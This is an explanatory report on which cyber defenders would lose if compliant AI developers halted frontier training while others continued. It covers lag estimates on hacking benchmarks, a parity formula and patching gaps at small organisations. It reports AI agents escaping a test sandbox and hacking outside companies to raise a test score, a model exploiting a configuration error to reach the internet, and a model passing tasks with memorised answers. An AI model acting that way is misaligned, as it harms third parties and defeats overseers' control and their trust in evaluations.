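# Which defenders lose most when compliant AI developers halt training and others continue

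## What would a halt stop, and who would keep training?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A halt is an agreed stop to training new ones. Calls to slow or stop frontier training moved into mainstream politics in 2026, after AI systems broke into other companies' computers during tests. A halt would create a problem for computer security, because the companies most likely to obey it are also leading suppliers of AI tools that find and fix software flaws. If they stop while others continue, attackers may in time have better AI than defenders. The usual claim is that hospitals, town governments and small software firms would be harmed as a result.

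### Training, release and access

Developers build a model in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. In post-training, they set it tasks, such as repairing a program, and strengthen behaviour that scores well, mainly through reinforcement learning (RL). Zilan Qian of the research institute GovAI cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%. A halt that covered only pre-training would therefore miss most of the computing that now improves models.

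Existing models stay in use during a halt, unless the agreement provides otherwise. A software vendor that uses an AI model to check its code can keep doing so. The vendor loses the later models that developers would have trained, so its loss starts at zero and grows.

If developers stopped only releases, they would keep training but hold the results in-house, perhaps giving a few partners early access. According to ChinaTalk's December 2026 essay *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, holding finished models back for longer safety tests does not count as slowing AI, since capability keeps growing inside the companies. Of these measures, cutting off access to existing models would hurt defenders most, because they would immediately lose the tools they already have.

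Actual proposals and pauses combine these measures. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has called for a negotiated freeze with China on both training and releasing new models, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. In September 2026, OpenAI suspended both the training of its most capable models and its own staff's use of them.

### From a flaw to a break-in

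A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that an attacker can use to break in. A patch is an update that removes the flaw, and it protects only those who install it. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before a fix exists.

If an attacker finds a software flaw first, the victims have no patch to install. If a researcher or the software's maker finds it first, the maker can publish a patch. But attackers can then compare the old version with the new one, work out what the flaw was, and attack everyone who has not updated yet. If attackers need five days to do this and a town needs thirty to install the patch, the town is open to attack for twenty-five days.

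Sometimes a fix is delayed before users can install it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool inside popular web software such as Node.js, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security hole, but released no new version at the time. They have since released updated versions.

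### Why hacking ability is the proposed trigger

OpenAI has already written a trigger of this kind for itself. Its Preparedness Framework, which covers the dangers of its own models, includes a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk. According to *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026), a model reaches that level when it can find and exploit zero-days in hardened (well-protected) systems without human help. Hacking suits a threshold because evaluators can test whether a model can break into a protected target.

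An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 is also a reason to halt training as well as release. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and the firm Modal Labs. They did so to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One of the two models involved was unreleased, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), so a ban on release alone would not have kept it from the attack.

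In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), extrapolates from this incident. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misdirected swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's fear rather than a measurement, but it explains why hacking came to dominate the argument about slowing down AI.

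The trigger is a problem because attackers and defenders need the same skill to find a flaw, before one writes an attack and the other a patch. OpenAI's September pause is an example. The company set teams of agents to break out of its restricted research environments. By its own account, reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source components, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed what it could and reported the rest to the software's maintainers and vendors. Brotli's developers published a record of the flaw in their software, which provides some outside confirmation.

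A model that crosses the hacking threshold is probably also one of the best tools a software maker could get for finding flaws, and the developers that train such models also supply them to security teams. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, responded to the break-in at his company by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to ABC News. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also counts AI among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

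### Where matters stood in December 2026

No binding halt was in force in early December 2026, and neither the US nor the Chinese government was asking for one. The debate had produced proposals, some short pauses by OpenAI and a voluntary accord.

The first proposal came from inside the industry. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that called on the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted to be able to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*), but did not ask for a stop or a pause. They reasoned that no company or country can slow development alone, according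 to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

OpenAI nevertheless stopped some of its own work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training. In August it disclosed that it had suspended some RL training for two weeks because of that incident and its assessment of Astra, a new model that, by Deutscher's account, its researchers had placed at the critical level. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer. It paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, and training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI set the terms of each pause and used the time to tighten its own security. Pauses this short are very weak evidence of how a year without new models would affect defenders.

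Amodei's September essay is the fullest plan from a developer. He proposes that companies first give outside evaluators the access that employees have, that developers in democratic countries then coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments finally seek agreement with authoritarian states. He says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also says that democracies acting alone can slow down by no more than their lead over China, because past that point Chinese projects that have not slowed would pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer, which makes the condition hard to satisfy because any lead can seem too small to give up.

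His follow-up essay, published at the end of November, more bluntly calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He instead proposes legislation with mandatory risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors. Eli Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He wants an actual pause in AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to convince China that the United States is serious, followed by hard negotiation over an international slowdown. If China's leaders turn out to be determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as the competition allows.

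Much of the disagreement is about how long it takes to make very advanced AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than the American lead would allow, and on that view only an agreement that includes China would be enough.

Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have backed some form of slowdown, though WKAR notes that they have different ideas about how to do it. Smaller AI firms object that a freeze would lock in the leaders' advantage. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies struck an illegal deal to slow down.

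President Trump rejects the idea. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". His administration has instead accepted a one-page accord, which Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed at the White House on 29 September. The accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors but states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). On 3 December officials and the six companies set dates for carrying it out. None of the commitments listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) limits training. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of December and have minimum internal standards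 in place by 31 January 2027.

Chinese officials also dismissed the calls for a slowdown, describing them as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. The state newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

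The two governments have agreed on narrower measures. They are setting up a hotline for AI incidents, and at a meeting in Shenzhen Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with that understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stressed that the understanding would not keep either country from pursuing a technological advantage.

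### Who would go on training

If governments agreed on a halt, some developers would probably remain outside it. A compliant developer is one that the halt binds and that obeys it. On present evidence, the compliant developers would most likely be the large American companies, whose leaders already say they want to slow down and whose data centres inspectors could visit.

Non-signatories, meaning countries that have not joined the agreement and developers based in them, would train openly. China would be the most important one if it stayed out, but a treaty between Washington and Beijing would still leave others. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, an open-source AI developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that its model trails the best from OpenAI and Anthropic by about six months. Bellamy fears that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever had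 the strongest model at the time dominate the market. A halt that did not cover his institute would instead give it a chance to close the six-month gap.

A covert program is training done in secret, inside or outside the countries that signed. A military laboratory might run one, or a company that reports one set of computers and trains on another. Amodei had this problem in mind when he wrote that any agreement with China needs either "ironclad verifiability" or terms loose enough that cheating would not be "militarily existential".

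Non-signatories and covert programs pose different problems for defenders. If a non-signatory publishes or sells its models, criminals can use them, but so can a hospital's software supplier if the supplier's government and lawyers allow it. Nobody outside a covert program can use its models, and defenders might not learn that the models exist until they are used in an attack.

Either group might also slow down. ChinaTalk's essay disputes the common assumption that Chinese developers would continue at the same rate. They have gained from following closely behind American developers, training on the outputs of stronger models and copying proven methods. They would have less to copy if the leaders stopped.

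Defenders fall into two broad groups. Under-resourced defenders are organisations with little or no security staff or budget, such as a small hospital, a town or a small software vendor. Upstream defenders, such as large vendors, open-source maintainers and security researchers, find and fix flaws in software that many others run. The Brotli developers are upstream, and a hospital whose website runs on Node.js is far downstream of them.

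A halt harms a town, a hospital or a maintainer of open-source code only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Under-resourced defenders already suffer attacks, so attacks on them during a halt would not show that the halt was responsible. If criminals break into a town's network through a flaw whose patch the town left uninstalled for half a year, they would quite possibly have done so without a halt. The halt may even spare some victims, because compliant developers would no longer be training stronger models that could escape from a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

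## How soon would models outside a halt overtake those inside it?

When a halt began, the best models outside it would still trail the best ones compliant developers had already trained. How long outside developers took to catch up would depend on how fast they progressed and on the lag (L), the number of months by which their best models trailed when the halt began.

Nobody can measure L directly without a halt, so researchers have compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. The comparison is a reasonable stand-in because the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, while the strongest closed models come from American ones.

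### How far behind the outsiders are at hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, made the most detailed measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models in July 2026. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as web attacks and cryptography. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. This held at all four levels of difficulty, but only 8 of the 70 tasks were at the expert level, so the evidence is limited for the hardest work.

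AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. In one, called "The Last Ones", a model that already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in sequence across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it used few networks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. From both tests, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months. It had earlier found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

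Two other groups got similar results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to estimate how long the hardest ones a model could manage would take a person. Open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. Lyptus also found that the length of the tasks models could manage had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could manage tasks about half as long as closed models could.

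Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results on hacking into a single score, the Cyber ECI. In its October 2026 report, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry wrote that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was the best open-weight model on this index and matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The outside models looked weaker in a joint test by the British and American institutes of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July. The institutes used ExploitBench, a benchmark that Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model is given a flaw and has to build a working attack that uses it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. The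 leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious result was being able to run any code on the target, which the American models achieved for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K3 for none.

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven of ten. The institutes call these results preliminary. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the scores measure what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

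A later test found the two sides much closer. The Romanian news agency Mediafax, citing WIRED, reports that the AI evaluation company Vals built two simulated corporate networks to test models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved customers can use, met about 81% of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73%. The gap was wider on the harder network, where a model had to break into one company to reach another. There, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21.

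An attempt with DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. Low prices partly make up for low reliability because an attacker can try repeatedly. If one attempt in ten succeeds, as with Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", an attacker who makes ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But a real target might notice the failed attempts, and nobody was defending these simulated networks.

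GLM-5.3 has come closest to a leading closed model. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, compares it with the company's own Claude Mythos Preview and describes Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated, complete exploits by itself. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four months later, in mid-August.

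Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the dangers of open models. But Lambert, who has argued that people exaggerate those dangers, also thinks GLM-5.3 has crossed the threshold that Mythos Preview set (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026).

### Why the measurements disagree

The tests covered different tasks. The security firm A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several web applications and had each model operate the firm's own attack software. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, and none of the five closed models did better than either, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The closed models were commercial ones from Google, xAI and OpenAI, with none from Anthropic. Open models evidently do well at spotting flaws in small web applications, but Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 fell short at turning a known browser flaw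 into a complete attack, which takes many more steps.

A lag in months also doesn't show how large the gap in ability is. Frontier models improve in jumps, and AISI counts those of April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared, among the largest it has seen. GLM-5.2 matched the models of February, so it was only four months behind, but those four months included the April jump. That is how it could be close on AISI's measure and still score 24% against 76% on ExploitBench in the same month.

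For the same reason, GLM-5.3's near-tie with Mythos Preview does not mean it matches the best closed models of August. Mythos Preview built complete exploits in about 14% of its attempts in Anthropic's test, while the leading models in the government test built them for about half of the flaws. Newer models or looser limits on each attempt may explain the difference.

Much also depends on the software around the model. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models on their ability to attack a network, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13 points. When Booz Allen connected it to an attack harness, software that links a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task, it rivalled Mythos, closing a gap of 67 points, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. In the same ranking, the open models Kimi K3 (38 points) and GLM-5.2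 (37) were just ahead of the closed Claude Opus 4.8 (36), so the order of open and closed models can also change with the set-up.

Some successes may not reflect skill. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had used memorised code in about 80% of the successes it examined (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The model solved 3 of 13 attack scenarios, and closed models had begun similar progress in December 2025, about eight months earlier. Public benchmarks probably overstate the ability of any model that has seen the answers. A Security avoided this problem by building its applications from scratch, and the open models still did well.

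The lag also grows by a day every day and drops when the next strong open model arrives. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, tracked general ability rather than hacking and found Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. Similarly, GLM-5.3 was four months behind Mythos Preview when Z.ai announced it and six months behind by mid-October.

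Six months is a reasonable working estimate of the lag behind the closed models that outsiders have been able to test. The true lag may be longer because, as Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A halt would stop the training of those models too, but if compliant developers could still share them with defenders, the defenders would start further ahead than public tests suggest.

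### From lag to parity

Suppose the best model inside the halt stays as it is from the first day. Measure ability in months of progress at the speed the frontier had before the halt, so that outsiders start L months back. The relative pace (r) is the number of such months that they gain in one calendar month. After t months they have gained r × t, and they draw level when that equals L:

**t = L / r**

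If developers outside the halt start six months behind and advance at the frontier's pre-halt speed (r = 1), they catch up after six months. If they advance at half that speed (r = 0.5), they catch up after twelve.

| Lag when the halt begins | Parity at r = 1 | Parity at r = 0.5 | Parity at r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
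| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |

Suppose the halted developers start L months ahead and outsiders make r months of progress per month. Once outsiders catch up, their lead t months into the halt is r × t − L. If L = 6, a two-year halt would end with outsiders six months ahead at r = 0.5 and eighteen months ahead at r = 1. Amodei's condition that democracies slow down by no more than their lead amounts to ending the halt before outsiders catch up.

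The relative pace, r, has so far been around 1 or somewhat higher. At the midpoints of AISI's ranges, the lag fell from about 8 months to 5.5 over roughly a year. Outsiders therefore made about 14.5 months of progress in 12, which makes r about 1.2. The ranges overlap, though, so r could easily be 1. The estimate also comes from a period when outsiders had stronger models to copy.

The formula wrongly assumes that capabilities inside the halt would stop improving. Compliant developers and security firms could keep building better harnesses for existing models, and Booz Allen's result suggests that this can help a great deal. Outsiders could do the same for their models, so this work would delay parity only if defenders built better harnesses than outsiders did.

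### What would set the pace after the leaders stopped

Developers outside the halt have far fewer chips. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes research on AI risk, reports that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. It says this difference alone should put Chinese models about 13 months behind American ones, but across dozens of general tests they trail by about six and a half months. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, closes roughly half the gap.

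These figures give a rough value for r. Suppose Chinese developers' own computing power lets them do today what American developers did 13 months ago, and that it keeps growing as fast as American computing power did. Without copying, they would need about 13 months to match today's best American models. They start 6.5 months behind, so r would be 6.5 / 13, or 0.5. With copying, their lag has held steady or shrunk, so r has been at least 1. The calculation is crude because it uses second-hand estimates of general ability rather than hacking ability, but it suggests that the slower case in the formula is realistic.

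Governments could push r lower, since much of China's computing power depends on American chips. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of it by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but they mainly rent time on them in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. Enforcement has had some effect. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from the two countries fell by about 80%.

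A halt could also raise r. American companies currently have too few chips, and Amazon says it cannot meet its customers' demand for computing power this year or next. If compliant developers stopped training, some of the capacity they now use would become available, and data-centre owners would look for other customers. Unless the agreement restricted who could rent the idle machines, developers outside it might rent them.

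Distillation would continue during the halt, because outsiders could still question the existing models and train on the answers. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. But the halt would end the supply of better models to copy, so copying would help outsiders most while they were catching up and very little after that.

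If r were 1 until parity and 0.5 afterwards, outsiders who started six months behind would catch up in six months. They would be three months ahead after one year and nine months ahead after two years. The lack of new material would barely delay overtaking, but it would halve the lead's growth after that.

Copying another company's model may pass on less hacking skill than other skills. The Decoder offers this as an explanation for why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on exploits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot, of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, though the allegation remains unproven. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so anyone who copied its models through the public service would get plenty of programming help but little hacking skill. If this explanation is right, outsiders have been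 able to get little hacking material from these models, so a halt would take little away from them.

They have also made fast progress through their own work. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all the gains to more reinforcement learning and new artificial training environments, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In the two months or so between the two announcements, Z.ai's models went from no complete exploits on ExploitBench to roughly matching Mythos Preview. This is the company's own account, and it does not rule out distillation. Still, it makes r = 0.5 look low for hacking, because a developer can apparently improve a model's hacking a good deal without first training a larger base model.

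Most of this evidence is consistent with models outside a halt matching those inside it six months to a year after the halt begins. They would catch up sooner on simple attacks, where open models already match some closed ones, and later on the most demanding exploits.

### Covert programs

A covert program could overtake much sooner than a non-signatory, which has to make up the whole lag. A secret team inside a company or government that had signed might have the newest models from the first day, so its L would be zero. A program elsewhere could also bring its L to zero by stealing the weights (the parameters) of the best compliant model, which it could then continue training.

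A non-signatory that starts level with the halted developers (L = 0) takes the lead immediately, even if it progresses slowly. At a quarter of the old frontier's speed, it is three months ahead after a year. A non-signatory that starts six months behind and moves at half the old frontier's speed only draws level after a year.

Such a program would still need computing power, and chips are difficult to hide in large numbers. 80,000 Hours describes a smuggling network that moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, partly by replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. It also describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. They had rented about 300 servers there, and planned to train a model and fly home with it. Renting the servers was legal, and no one has reported that the engineers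 belonged to a covert program. But a country that had signed a halt could use the same method to train outside its borders, where inspectors might not look.

Whether a few hundred servers would be enough depends on what the program was trying to do. Pre-training a new frontier model takes far more. Improving a stolen model's hacking ability might take much less, as GLM-5.3's rapid gains on an unchanged base model suggest, although post-training at the leading companies now also uses large amounts of computing power. Secrecy would also prevent the program from recruiting openly or funding itself through paying customers.

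State hacking operations can last for years. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a Chinese contractor group that ran scanning and relay systems from 2018 until 2026, when US authorities seized the web domains behind them. The group worked for a company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security. A hacking group is much smaller than a training site and uses far less electricity, so this case is only weak evidence that a covert AI program could last as long.

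An attack would not necessarily expose the program either. In July, a largely automated attack compromised at least 85 accounts in Taiwanese government systems. The Israeli security firm Dream, which analysed the attack, could not determine which AI model the attackers had used. If a covert model carried out a similar attack, the victims might attribute it to one of the many models that anyone can download.

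### Which outside models defenders could use

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders who have the best closed models can fix flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. While frontier training continues, each new closed model renews that head start. In a halt, the head start ends once outside models catch up. What happens after that depends on whether the outside developers publish their models.

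If they do, attackers and defenders get the better model on the same day. Defenders lose their head start but do not fall behind in access. They already use outside models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company analysed the attack with GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on American models had hindered its work, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI points out that open models also suit some defenders because they can run them on their own machines without sending data to a supplier. Even Anthropic, in its warning about GLM-5.3, acknowledges that the model's abilities can help people secure their systems.

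Defenders would benefit less than criminals. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported findings outside its assigned lead at least 4.5% of the time, compared with less than 2.5% for the other models. This hardly matters to a criminal, but a defender's tool that strays from its task may access systems its owner has no permission to test. An open model is also of little use to an organisation that has nobody to run it or act on its findings.

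Defenders cannot run a covert model on their own code or study it to learn what kinds of flaws it finds. If a covert program's model is three months ahead of every model defenders can get, only attackers can find the flaws that require a model of that strength.

A non-signatory that now publishes its models could also stop doing so once it took the lead. Chinese companies publish their strongest models partly because they are behind, and doing so earns them little. 80,000 Hours puts the combined income of the six leading ones at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A company with the world's best model would have good commercial reasons to stop giving it away, and its government might have military ones. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting flaws.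 A two-week delay makes little difference to defenders, but a non-signatory that had overtaken the compliant developers could withhold its next model altogether, and defenders would then have no more access to it than to a covert one.

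## Why are hospitals, municipalities and small vendors easier to attack?

If models developed outside the halt overtook the ones defenders use, some organisations would be in much more danger than others. Many under-resourced defenders have escaped serious attacks so far mainly because criminals had more profitable uses for their time.

Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that AI is removing this protection. They call an organisation "trailing-edge" if it depends on old software, staffs security poorly and installs patches slowly. The term covers careless large companies as well as under-resourced defenders.

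### Why small targets used to be safe

Before AI, an attack took skilled labour at nearly every step, from choosing a target to moving between its machines and finding data worth stealing. Murphy and Stone cite a 2017 RAND study in which turning a flaw into a working exploit took about three weeks on average. Few people have the necessary skills, many of them can earn a good living legally, and those who turn to crime risk arrest. Criminals therefore left many easy targets alone.

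Murphy and Stone make this argument in words, but a simple inequality captures it. An attacker who wants money will attack when

**p × v > c + f**

where p is the chance of success, v is what a success is worth to the attacker, c is the cost of carrying out the attack, and f is the expected cost of arrest and punishment. Suppose a criminal has a 10% chance of getting $20,000 out of a small clinic. The attack is worth $2,000 on average, so nobody will spend $5,000 of skilled labour on it. If an AI agent can do most of the work for $100, the clinic becomes a target even when f is $1,000.

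AI lowers c, the attacker's cost, by doing work that people used to do. When Murphy and Stone wrote, models could already break into some vulnerable systems on their own if given the address and a short description of the flaw. Costs have since become very low, at $2 to $3 per attempt with DeepSeek's model in Vals's tests.

AI also increases the number of potential attackers, because a model can help a beginner rent servers, scan a network and run standard hacking tools. It may make attackers harder to identify, too. Investigators identify hackers partly by habits such as reused code, working hours and file names. An AI agent can write new code for each attack and work around the clock, so it leaves fewer of these clues.

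Finally, AI shortens the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attack that uses it, which raises p. When a vendor releases a patch, it usually also publishes a short description of the flaw and a list of affected versions in the CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue of known flaws. In the past this was rarely enough to build an attack, and many attacks began only after a researcher published demonstration code. But one researcher built an exploit for a flaw in Erlang's remote-login software by asking GPT-4 to analyse the patches. Murphy and Stone report that one of them exploited several serious flaws within hours, using only the CVE descriptions, the software's public change history and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models predate 2025, so a halt to new training would not take this ability away from attackers.

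Faster exploit development hurts organisations that patch slowly, even if their patching doesn't change. The installation rate (q) is the share of available patches that an organisation installs before it is attacked through the flaw. Suppose a town updates its computers once a month, so a new patch waits anywhere from 0 to 30 days. If attackers need 21 days to build an exploit and then strike at once, the town installs 70% of patches in time, and q is 0.7. If they need three days, q falls to 0.1.

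A patch can also lead attackers to other flaws of the same kind. In 2025, days after Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software, Chinese state hackers began using a similar one that was still unpatched. Finding victims has become easier too. Scanning tools can check every address in IPv4, the internet's older addressing system, in a few minutes, and AI can pick out the machines running an outdated version.

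Finally, Murphy and Stone argue that badly defended organisations cannot improve quickly. Their main example is Equifax, an American credit-reporting agency. On 6 March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, an open-source tool that Equifax used for its web applications, announced a serious flaw. The Department of Homeland Security warned Equifax, and its staff patched their systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in on 13 May and stole the records of about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the break-in. An audit years earlier had listed eight weaknesses in how Equifax handled patches and recommended automated tools and a proper inventory, but the company had not carried out the recommendations.

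Murphy and Stone say that companies tend to spend on security only after an attack. If many organisations were attacked at once, they would all try to hire from the same small pool of specialists, and repairs could take years.

### Who installs patches

The argument depends on how badly organisations defend themselves. Much of the evidence comes from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025*, an annual study by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Home Office. Murphy and Stone cite its findings that 32% of UK businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19% had trained any staff in security in the past year.

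The next edition, DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), covers 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities and shows little change in patching. The share of businesses with a two-week policy was 34%, and among charities it was 20%. Two-factor authentication rose to 47%, while training stayed at 19%. Larger firms did much better, with a two-week policy at 56% of medium and 73% of large businesses. The same pattern holds for most other measures:

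| Share of UK businesses, 2025/2026 | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a formal policy on cyber security | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Trained staff in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Review the risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| Pay an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |

Micro businesses, which have fewer than ten employees, seldom have anyone whose job is security. When DSIT's interviewers asked micro businesses for the person most responsible for it, they usually reached the chief executive, the owner or another senior manager, and only 3% were in an IT role. In small businesses, they most often reached a general office manager. Many of these firms therefore depend on a contractor. One construction company told DSIT that its contractor finds and fixes vulnerabilities, so its q depends on how quickly the contractor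 works.

A patching policy is only a rough guide to q. Some firms without one still get prompt updates because their phones, browsers and online services update themselves. Murphy and Stone note that vendors of cloud software, which runs on the vendor's own computers, can patch it for every customer. Other firms have a policy and still miss machines, as Equifax did. An organisation also can't update everything unless it knows what it owns, and only 29% of UK businesses keep a list of their critical assets.

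### What counts against the argument

Murphy and Stone accept that AI will help defenders too. It can fix flaws, review new code before release and keep an inventory that would probably have included Equifax's forgotten application. They expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage in spotting intruders, because defenders control their own networks and can watch everything on them.

Murphy and Stone doubt that trailing-edge organisations will benefit from AI soon. Vendors already write most fixes in time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, says that vendors met its deadline, normally 90 days, on 96.9% of the zero-days it reported. The delay comes when customers have to install the fixes. Monitoring tools also have to be fitted to each organisation's network, which takes staff and money. DSIT's figures support Murphy and Stone's doubt, since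 only 21% of UK businesses had adopted any AI tools and 45% considered AI irrelevant to them. But they accept that small organisations gain indirectly whenever a large vendor uses AI to secure software that those organisations already run.

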